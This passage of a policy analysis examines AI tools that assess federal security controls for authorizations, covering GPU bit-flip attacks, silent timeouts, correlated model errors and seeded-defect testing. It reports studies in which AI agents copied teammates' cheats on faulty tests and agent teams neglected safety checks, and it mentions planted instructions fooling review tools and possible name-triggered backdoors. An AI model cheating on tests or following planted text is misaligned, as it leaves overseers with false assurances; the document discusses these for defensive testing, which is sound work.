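In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on the memory of a discrete NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000. They produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked, and used four of these against five image-recognition models. One flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26 to 0.08 percent.

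The damage depended on which bit flipped. The models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, in which five bits set the scale and ten set the digits. Flipping the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the number by 65,536, so a parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the calculations that use it. Flipping one of the digit bits tested in the experiment would change 0.01 only to about 0.0105. Two of the four flips hit the highest scale bit and cut the models' average accuracy from 71.26 percent to below 0.1 percent. The other two hit digit bits and left it at 71.24 percent.

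These are the worst results from 50 attempts with each flip, in which the attacker moved the model's data to hit different parameters. But with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of the models' accuracy on average.

For the attack to work, the attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's data placed in a vulnerable part of memory, which was possible because a popular memory manager immediately reuses freed space. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flip, also had to be off. It is off by default on such GPUs, and turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. The researchers found no flips on two other GPU models and did not attack a language model.

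ECC no longer offers complete protection. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack that caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with ECC off, compared with 16 in the original attack. These included 387 pairs of flips and two groups of three that were too close together for ECC to have repaired.

Error-correcting code (ECC) detects two bit flips and shuts the GPU down, so the fault is no longer silent. But it may miscorrect three flips to a wrong value and let the program continue. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average. The researchers also used the attack to gain control of the computer, which would let an attacker alter findings without relying on a chance bit flip.

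According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for U.S. research, NVIDIA responded that users should still use ECC but should also restrict the GPU's access to the rest of the computer, review who shares the GPU, and monitor for memory errors and unexpected resets. Running an assessment tool on a GPU that no one else uses would remove the easiest route for either attack.

A collapse like the one in *GPUHammer* would do limited harm to an assessment, because a language model damaged that badly would probably produce gibberish and someone would stop using it. A moderate decline is more dangerous. Suppose a fault raises a tool's miss rate from 10 to 20 percent, so that it misses an average of 3 of the 15 gaps instead of 1.5. If its misses are independent, the tool would still miss three or more gaps in about 18 percent of such assessments without the fault. Even an expert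 who knew all 15 gaps could not tell from one assessment whether the tool had a fault, so finding a decline of this size takes repeated testing.

### Checks that time out

The simplest silent fault can start with an ordinary timeout, when the software stops waiting before the model answers. Suppose a tool calls its model once for each of 300 controls, and 4 percent of the calls time out. A programmer has set the software to record "no finding" after a timeout and move on, so that one slow reply doesn't stop the whole run. The next step lists every control with a finding of "other than satisfied" and marks the rest as satisfied. Twelve controls pass although neither the model nor a person has examined them.

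| Record after a time-out | What the official receives | Unexamined controls that pass |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding" | 300 apparent results | 12 |
| "Not assessed" | 288 results and a list of 12 controls still to examine | 0 |

If time-outs are random and 15 of the 300 controls have gaps, the 12 unexamined controls contain 0.6 gaps on average (12 × 15/300), and the chance of at least one is about 47 percent. But time-outs are probably not random, because a control that covers many systems has more evidence and takes longer to judge. It also has more places for something to be wrong. If 15 percent of the slow controls had gaps, the 12 would contain 1.8 on average, in addition to any gaps the model missed in the controls it examined.

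Recording "not assessed" creates some work, because a person has to examine every control that stays unassessed. The software can reduce that work by first repeating the failed calls. If a busy server caused the delays, most calls will succeed the second time. If the repeated calls fail at the same 4 percent rate, only about half a control will remain on average. If the evidence is too long to process within the time limit, the repeated call will also fail, and the tool needs a longer limit or smaller questions.

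If the official form offers only "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", the tool should enter "other than satisfied" for an unexamined control and give the time-out as the reason. NIST's rule on insufficient information allows this. If all 12 controls stayed unexamined and the time-outs were random, about 11 of these entries would be false alarms, but each would include the reason.

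## How single errors become an authorization decision

An authorizing official usually relies on the overall determination, not on the 300 findings behind it. Whether a wrong finding affects the decision depends on how the tool combines it with the others, who reviews it, and how many other authorizations rely on the same assessment.

### One gap among 300 controls

Suppose a system satisfies 299 of its 300 controls, and the exception is multi-factor login for administrators. A simple score would be 99.7 percent, which most dashboards would show in green. But an attacker who steals one administrator's password could switch off many of the other controls, including logging. The score doesn't reflect this risk because it counts every control equally.

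Weighting the controls helps little unless the weights are very large. If administrator login counts ten times as much as any other control, the score falls only to 299/309, or 96.8 percent. That control would have to count more than 33 times as much to bring the score below 90 percent. A safer rule is to list the critical controls and block any automatic recommendation to authorize while one of them has a gap, whatever the total score. The Pentagon made critical controls one of ten principles in its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a September 2025 plan to move away from static checklists. But Carroll found that authorizing officials rarely document which controls they care about most, so a vendor may have no list to build into its tool.

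Scoring also treats controls as independent, even when they depend on one another. An official might accept slow patching on a server because only administrators with multi-factor login can reach that server. If the finding on administrator login is wrong, the official has accepted a much larger risk than they realized, even though the tool reported the patching problem correctly.

The list of critical controls works only for gaps that the tool reports. If the tool wrongly marks administrator login as satisfied, the score is 100 percent and nothing blocks the recommendation.

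### The chance of missing at least one gap

Suppose a system has 15 gaps and the tool independently catches each with probability 0.9. The chance that it catches all 15 is 0.9^15, or about 21 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool finds 90 percent of gaps, yet about 79 percent of assessments of such a system would contain at least one false "satisfied".

A second reviewer who also misses 10 percent of gaps can greatly reduce this risk. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both miss a given gap 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If the second reviewer repeats 60 percent of the first one's misses, that rises to 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent.

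| Reviewers | Miss rate per gap | Average gaps missed | Chance of missing at least one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1.5 | 79% | 14 |
| Two, independent errors | 1% | 0.15 | 14% | 28 |
| Two, 60% of errors repeated | 6% | 0.9 | 60% | 20 |

The table is based on the assumptions that both reviewers examine every control, that a gap counts as caught if either one reports it, and that each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of the 285 working controls, with the same overlap as for misses. If the tool instead reported a gap only when both reviewers flagged it, two independent reviewers would miss 19 percent of gaps, nearly twice as many as one reviewer alone.

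The calculation also assumes that every gap is equally hard to find and that missing one does not make missing another more likely. In practice, misses often come in groups, for example when retrieval leaves out a whole appendix. In the extreme case, a single reviewer would miss all 15 gaps in 10 percent of assessments and none in the rest. The average would still be 1.5 missed gaps per assessment, and the chance of missing at least one would fall from 79 to 10 percent, but each failure would be much more serious.

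### How often models repeat each other's errors

Recent models come close to the example's 60 percent on at least one kind of task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with a known correct choice. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two models were both wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

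If two reviewers have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, that probability is about 0.60. Applying the study's margin of error for ρ gives a range of about 0.47 to 0.71 for the probability. These figures cover all wrong choices between two answers, so the overlap for missed security gaps could be higher or lower.

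Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Across six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By a similar calculation, such a model would still repeat about 43 percent of the leading model's errors, because it is wrong so often. If it also wrongly flagged a third of the working controls, the agency would have about 95 false alarms to investigate.

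An older and much larger comparison also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they have different developers and designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. This is a different measure from the 60 percent in the example, which is the chance that a second reviewer misses what the first one missed. Because better models' errors overlap more, an agency that replaces both of its models with better ones may gain less from the second than before.

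Adding more models soon stops helping. By a standard formula, k votes with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) tested how well nine models from seven families judged the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that groups of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions. The models are old and the questions were often ambiguous, so the exact figures may not apply to security controls.

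A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. In an assessment, a model that disagrees with the majority may be the only one to detect a security gap, so sending disagreements to a person makes more sense than settling them by vote.

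The best second check is probably something other than a language model, such as a script that lists every account able to log in with only a password. The script can also be wrong, but it is unlikely to be wrong about the same controls as a model that reads policies.

### Teams of agents

Some tools may divide an assessment among several agents instead of having one model repeat another's work. One agent might assess the access controls and another the database. The contractors' separate database logins concern both, so each agent could reasonably leave them to the other.

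Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in software development in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine, with a manager and eight coders all running on the same model, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

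The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's program did. The drop was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't predict how a team will do from a test of one agent, or from a test of the same team on other work.

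Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. They explained the news results less well.

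The most reliable remedy in the study combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. A security assessment could likewise have a lead, preferably a person rather than an agent, who is responsible for the whole determination and can reopen any finding. The evidence is indirect, because the study used only Claude models and no agent had to judge a security control.

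Agents that see each other's work can also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code, so honest agents could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Four percent of agents cheated when the shared record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

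Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread.

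A similar shortcut in an assessment would be recording "satisfied" without opening the evidence. If the software accepts any finding with every field filled in, other agents reading a shared log would see that the shortcut works. Nobody has shown this happening in an assessment, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

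If each agent had to record its own finding before seeing the others, it would have no example to copy, and the reviews would be more independent. Starting each control with a fresh agent should also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent rate among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

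### One assessment, many authorizations

Once an official has signed an authorization, other agencies may rely on it. Congress encouraged this for unclassified cloud services in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which created a "presumption of adequacy". If one agency has authorized a service, others can presume that the security assessment was good enough.

Under Carroll's plan, military and intelligence officials would automatically accept one another's ATOs for systems that meet the critical controls, with exceptions such as nuclear submarines and new fighter aircraft. Continuous AI red teaming would be the safeguard against errors in the original assessment.

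Suppose 20 agencies use the same cloud service, the service has one serious gap, and each assessment has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If every agency does its own independent assessment, an average of two will miss the gap, but at least one will almost certainly find it and can warn the rest. If one agency assesses the service and the other 19 accept its result, the average is still two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 miss the gap.

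If 20 agencies run the same assessment tool on the same package, their assessments may be little better than one, because the tool will tend to miss the same gap each time. An official who sees 20 approvals could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

Reciprocity spreads errors more slowly than the policies suggest. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the Defense Department had only partly set up a process for ATO reciprocity. According to Carroll, officials often can't search for one another's packages or open them without permission. Repeating an assessment is wasteful, but it gives someone another chance to find the gap.

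That chance is smaller than it looks when a program office reuploads the old documents as its new package, which Carroll says often happens. A receiving official could get much of the benefit of a second assessment by retesting only the critical controls, with a different tool or by hand. The official should also record which findings came from the other agency, so that a later correction reaches every authorization that depends on them.

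### Continuous authorization

A traditional ATO can leave an error in place for years. Porchia and Finkenstadt explain that an Air Force ATO stands until the system changes substantially, the risk changes or three years pass. Under continuous authorization, an official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without a new ATO for each one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, adopted this approach in 2018, and the Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024.

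Frequent checks can correct an error much sooner. If a tool misses a gap because one scan failed, it may well find the gap the next day. But the script in the earlier example would overlook the emergency administrator account every day. Over three years of daily checks, the agency would collect 1,095 false reports that all administrators use multi-factor login.

Suppose again that a tool misses 10 percent of gaps, and that it will always miss 6 percent of all gaps for a permanent reason, such as a script that never looks in the right place. Repeated checks will quickly find most of the other 4 percent, so the miss rate falls toward 6 percent. Only a different kind of check can lower it further.

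Continuous authorization can also remove the deadline that forces someone to take a fresh look at the system. Even under ordinary ATOs, the rules do not define precisely which changes are significant enough to need another review. If a tool wrongly classifies a change as minor, nobody reassesses the controls that the change affected. An agency could limit this risk by giving each critical finding its own expiry date and requiring a person to re-examine it by a different method before then.

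### What a human reviewer can catch

Most proposals for AI in authorizations keep a person at the end of the process, but that person may have little time to check the findings. Suppose an official is responsible for 200 systems, each with 300 controls and an ATO that lasts three years. That comes to 20,000 findings a year. At five minutes each, checking them all would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of one person's working year. Checking only ten critical controls per system would take about 56 hours a year.

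People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a mostly reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the volunteers using it were more likely to miss the event than those who watched the instruments without an aid. A false "satisfied" is a similar error because it gives the official no prompt to look further.

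Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent. In a study closer to security work, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that people who used an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to think their code was secure.

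None of these experiments involved authorizing officials, so the effect on an ATO could be much larger or smaller. An official may be in a worse position than the radiologists, who could see the whole image. An inexpensive precaution is to have a reviewer judge the critical controls from the evidence before seeing the tool's findings.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the resources. According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, on well-analyzed networks, and under a "really good risk management framework". Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and argued for keeping people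 involved.

Rojas was talking about AI in general, not authorizations. His conditions would sensibly limit the damage an agent could do, but they would not make its findings more accurate. If agents also do the security assessments, the risk management framework that is supposed to justify letting them work unsupervised would depend partly on their own work.

### Comparing AI with human assessors

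In response to concerns about automation bias, Carroll says human assessors already rely on checklists they may not understand. A good assessor needs to know the threats, the software, the mission and the Risk Management Framework, and few people know all four. Some assessors struggle even with containers, a common way of packaging software.

Making mistakes is not enough reason to reject an AI tool, since one that misses 10 percent of gaps would be an improvement on assessors who miss 30 percent. But it also matters which gaps are missed. A widely used tool can miss the same gap in every agency, whereas different assessors are more likely to miss different gaps. Human assessors who share a checklist have this problem too, though probably to a lesser degree.

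Carroll would retrain assessors to audit the work of AI systems. That could make better use of scarce experts, but Carroll accepts that some staff will still need deep technical knowledge to check the output. An assessor who does not understand containers will struggle to tell whether a model's finding about them is right.

Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data, shows how badly an authorization decision can go wrong without AI. According to a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica, the Justice Department authorized the product in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft and then the department reviewed it. The authorization put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", and other agencies began to use it while FedRAMP was still reviewing it.

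FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have them, and the program ended the review in October 2023. The review restarted in 2024 under a new director. The new team reviewed only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the product's overall security.

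FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High. A former reviewer said two assessment firms had also told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and has since met the conditions attached to the authorization, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says it has strengthened oversight since 2020.

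The failure resembles the one in the agent teams, because each organization could point to another that had checked. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessments by Kratos and the Justice Department. FedRAMP's parent agency now says the program's role is to give agencies enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But many agencies lack the staff to judge a service's security themselves.

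A more accurate assessment tool would probably not have changed the decision, because the reviewers already knew the evidence was inadequate. They were under pressure to approve the product because so many agencies depended on it, and faster approvals could create that dependence sooner. A tool could also have made things worse by treating Microsoft's paper on its encryption strategy as proof, even though the paper lacked the details the reviewers wanted. FedRAMP attached a report warning agencies of the unknown risks, which a tool that reduced the package to a score could easily have left out.

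## Testing an assessment tool before and during use

An agency cannot tell from a finished report how many gaps a tool missed, because an incorrect "satisfied" finding looks the same as a correct one. It can find out by testing the tool on packages whose gaps it already knows, including gaps that testers add for this purpose, called seeded defects. If a tool reports 285 of 300 seeded defects, it missed 5 percent of them.

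### How many seeded defects a test needs

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a tool works well, because a mediocre tool can get one by luck. If a tool misses a share m of gaps, and its misses are independent, it finds all n seeded gaps with probability (1 − m)^n.

If a tool finds all n seeds in a test, testers can estimate an upper limit on its miss rate, m, by finding the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the approximate upper limit at 95 percent confidence, so supporting a miss rate below 1 percent takes about 300 seeds with no misses. The limit rises quickly if the tool misses any.

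| Seeds | Upper limit if none missed | If one missed | If three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% | 44% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Requiring a perfect score also rejects good tools. One that misses only 0.5 percent of gaps would find all 300 seeds just 22 percent of the time. Allowing one miss among about 475 seeds gives equally strong evidence, but the agency must choose the pass mark before the test. If a vendor runs the 300-seed test ten times with new seeds and reports only the best result, a tool that misses 1 percent of gaps has about a 40 percent chance of showing a perfect score.

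The seeds must also differ from one another. Suppose testers make 30 variations on each of ten gaps, and the tool always catches either all the variations on a gap or none. The test then contains only ten independent trials, so a perfect score supports an upper limit of about 26 percent on the tool's miss rate, rather than the 1 percent that 300 independent trials would support.

At 15 seeds per package, a 300-seed test needs 20 packages. Testers can use the other 5,700 controls in those packages to measure false alarms, provided that someone has confirmed those controls are in place. When the tool flags a control that nobody seeded, testers should investigate before counting it as a false alarm, because the tool may have found a real gap.

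### Realistic, secret and hostile test material

A test is more realistic if it uses gaps that penetration testers or incident investigators found after an assessor had passed the control. The people testing the tool can rebuild the package as it stood when the assessor missed the gap. A made-up sentence such as "multi-factor login is disabled" is easier to write, but few real packages state their gaps so plainly. Even tests built from real cases leave out gaps that nobody has found.

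Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In the tests on clinical notes, AI judges were much worse at noticing a missing fact than an altered one, so a test made only of altered sentences would probably make a tool look better than it is. Errors planted in documents also don't test the first step of an assessment, collecting the evidence. To test that step, the agency can create gaps in a working copy of a system, for example by adding an emergency account without multi-factor login or leaving a server off the scanner's target list.

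Seeds lose their value if the vendor sees them, because its developers can adjust the tool to catch those gaps. Seeds may also end up in a model's training data. NIST has started a program, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that avoids this problem by running volunteered AI models on blind data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve image analysis, but the same arrangement would suit security packages. An agency that sends its seeds to a commercial model over the internet should at least bar the provider from training on them and regularly replace some of them.

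The test should also include hostile documents. Testers can put the same gap in two copies of a package, plant instructions or false assurances in one, and compare the findings. They need time to try the planted text on the tool and revise it, because revised text fooled the commercial code-review tools far more often than stock phrases did. The 3/n limit does not cover such attacks, because it holds only if future gaps resemble a random draw from the same source as the seeds, and an attacker picks whatever wording works best.

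Testers should also seed a copy of the package the agency is about to assess, in case the model has a backdoor that is triggered by that product's name.

### Checks while the tool is in use

A test before purchase shows how the tool worked at the time. Several other measures can protect later findings, but each misses some errors.

| Measure | Catches or prevents | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Unannounced changes to the model | Faults in the provider's servers and software |
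| Repeated seeded test | Lasting declines in accuracy | Brief faults, and gaps unlike the seeds |
| Stored inputs and outputs | Altered findings, lost or cut-off text | Evidence that was already false on collection |
| Protected log | Later edits and deletions | False entries from a compromised tool |
| Human recheck of passes | Real gaps that resemble no seed | Most individual errors, if the sample is small |
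| Fixed code for settings | Misreading, planted text, varying answers | Anything outside the code's scope |

Repeated testing can detect silent faults that a single assessment cannot. If a fault doubles a tool's miss rate from 10 to 20 percent, the tool will miss about 60 of 300 seeds instead of 30, and chance would rarely move the count by more than ten. At the roughly 8 cents per control that Saha and Shukla paid, testing the 300 seeded controls would cost about $25, and testing all 20 packages about $500. An agency could afford to test the 300 controls every night and all 20 packages after each change to the model, instructions, retrieval software, connectors or reference documents. A fault that affects only two or three requests in 300, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first, could still go unnoticed.

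Reusing the same seeds makes changes easier to spot, but it also lets developers gradually fit the tool to those seeds. The agency therefore needs a fixed set for detecting changes and a fresh, secret set for estimating the miss rate. It also needs a plan for when the provider retires the fixed model version. Running the old and new versions on both sets would show which findings change.

To replay a finding, an investigator needs the evidence, the passages in their original order, the instructions, the model version, the settings and the model's full answer. The replay should match exactly if the serving engine gives repeatable answers. If it doesn't, the investigator can run the request repeatedly. If the stored finding is "satisfied" and 20 replays all give "other than satisfied", the same formula gives an upper limit of about 14 percent on the chance that any one run returns "satisfied".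 Such a result is reason to suspect tampering or a fault, but it doesn't prove either.

If the log is on a separate system where the tool cannot alter it, the agency can also compare counts, since 300 findings should have 300 recorded model answers. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include centralized, tamper-resistant logging and automated testing of changes, but they would apply to an assessment tool only if its vendor sold it as a cloud service and sought a 20x certification for it.

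People should recheck a random sample of "satisfied" findings, with extra checks on critical controls. In the 300-control example, the tool that misses 20 percent of the gaps passes about 274 controls, three of them wrongly. A random sample of 30 of those passes has only about a 30 percent chance of including a wrong one. Pooling the samples from 20 systems gives 600 rechecked passes, which is enough to estimate how often the tool's passes are wrong.

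Even when few of its passes are wrong, a tool can miss a large share of the gaps. If a recheck of 600 passes found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate among passes would be 0.5 percent. In a system with about 272 passes and 15 gaps, that limit allows 1.4 missed gaps, or 9 percent of the total. Seeded gaps give a tighter limit on the miss rate for less work because every item checked is a gap. The recheck is still necessary because it is the only one of these tests that uses real gaps in the agency's own systems.

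Reviewers should check the system itself rather than the tool's justification. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the agency can plant defects in their sample to measure how many they miss.

When software can read a setting directly, the agency should use fixed code for that check and use the model only for evidence that needs interpretation. A model can help write the code if a person reviews it. The code needs its own seeded test. For example, testers can turn off multi-factor login on several kinds of account and confirm that the check fails each time.

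### What FedRAMP requires of assessors

FedRAMP's rules for the independent assessors of cloud services come closest to requiring such tests. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors' two main duties are to verify that the provider has implemented the measures it documented and to validate that those measures work. In FedRAMP's example of a firewall, verification shows that the blocking rules are in place, and validation shows that they block traffic. In a note under each duty, FedRAMP instructs assessors to examine the measures technically and not simply review documentation or screenshots.

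The draft rules were stricter. In the May preview, FedRAMP (2026) barred 20x assessors from relying on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except when judging the process that produced it. Assessors also had to check the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the provider's automated and human checks, and whether those checks covered all the listed resources. Neither rule is in the final ruleset on independent assessment, though the note about documentation and screenshots remains from the first.

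FedRAMP's guidance advises assessors to examine "the measurement system" as well as the security measures, tracing important results from the source data through the code to the final report. It also advises them to scrutinize evidence from opaque tools and to test whether an automated check produces the same result from the same facts. A language model could easily fail that test if its answers vary between runs.

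Guidance is harder to enforce than a rule. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", which are requirements they cannot find in writing on FedRAMP's website. If an assessor asked for a seeded test of a provider's evidence tool, the provider might object that the request is a ghost rule. The assessor could reply that it has a binding duty to validate effectiveness and cannot meet that duty with results from an untested tool.

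None of these assessment rules mentions AI, and how far they apply depends on who uses it:

- *The provider.* If a provider uses a model to produce evidence, the assessor has to look behind that evidence at the actual measures. This is the best-covered case, and FedRAMP also excludes generated text from deterministic telemetry.
- *The assessor.* An assessor who uses a model still has both duties and must summarize how the assessment was done. But the ruleset does not require the assessor to measure the model's error rate, or specifically to disclose its use.
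- *The agency.* An agency that uses a model to read the finished package is outside the assessor rules altogether. In the May preview, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) required agencies to review each report on changes to a service, but the requirement did not address whether a model could do the reading.

Under the Rev5 assessment schedule, a false "satisfied" can also go unchecked for longer than a reported problem. A control with a negative finding must be in the next annual assessment, but one that passed may wait up to three years unless it is on the list that assessors must cover every year. Multi-factor login for privileged accounts is on that list for classes B, C and D, but the specific control on disabling accounts is on it only for C and D. FedRAMP recommends assessing every control each year, which would put passed and failed controls on the same schedule. Under 20x, the annual assessment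 must already include all the Key Security Indicators for classes B, C and D.

### NIST's overlays and draft guide

An overlay adapts NIST's control catalog to a particular technology or use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to write overlays for securing AI. NIST called it Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 20, 2026, when it renamed the project to comply with an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

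The overlays are far from finished. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay on predictive AI, which uses predictive maintenance and résumé screening as examples. The planned overlays on generative AI and agents, which are more relevant to assessment tools, come later. NIST intended to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December, the project page still had only the concept paper and the January outline. The overlays will be optional even when finished, since NIST invites organizations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

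The project's stated aim is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered the data, so a wrong finding still meets that goal if it is stored unaltered. The outline warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behavior, including its accuracy, and says organizations should not deploy models that fail the organizations' own quality metrics. An agency could make a maximum miss rate one of those metrics, but the outline suggests no figure and discusses the metrics mainly as benchmarks for resisting attacks. The overlays would therefore help most with intrusions and tampering. For example, the outline recommends separate identities for automated services, which would limit the damage from a stolen connector password.

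NIST's draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) also contains advice on using AI to judge an organization's security. It concerns the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of desired security outcomes that is separate from the Risk Management Framework behind an ATO. NIST released the draft on August 19 and took comments until October 15, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*.

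One sample prompt in the NIST guide tells the model to list every conclusion that rests on a documented process instead of observed practice. This is sensible, given how readily models seem to accept written claims. But NIST stresses that its examples are not assessment or assurance methods. The guide requires nothing of agencies, and its main safeguards are review by qualified people and comparison of several AI tools, whose errors may overlap. It makes users responsible for validating the output but does not explain how to measure the error rate. The guide's simulated records from a fictional bank would be useful for practice, but they could not serve as a secret test because they are public.

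### OMB's "high-impact AI" category

There appears to be no federal rule specifically for AI that judges security controls. The nearest general rule is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which sets out how agencies should use and govern AI. The memo has stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses. According to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), these are uses in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, privacy, access to government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets.

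Security assessment is not one of the listed areas, so whether the category covers a tool depends on the system being assessed and on how the official uses the tool's output. A tool that assesses a federal dam's control system could qualify, because a bad authorization could endanger critical infrastructure, but one that assesses an internal booking system for meeting rooms probably would not. Even for the dam, the agency could argue that the official's own judgment is the principal basis for the decision, though that argument is weak if the official saw only the tool's summary.

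Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* reports that OMB also refers to risks from using AI to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" a decision. This wording suggests that a tool can create a risk the agency must manage even if a person signs the authorization. However, it describes the risks of uses already classed as high-impact, and agencies decide which uses those are.

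If an agency classifies its assessment tool as high-impact, it must test the tool before use, write an impact assessment and monitor performance. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* adds that agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices. Agencies must safely stop using AI that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer publishes a waiver. The required practices would support a seeded test, but they don't set a maximum miss rate. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes that national security systems are exempt. This exemption covers many of the military and intelligence systems for which faster authorization is most attractive.

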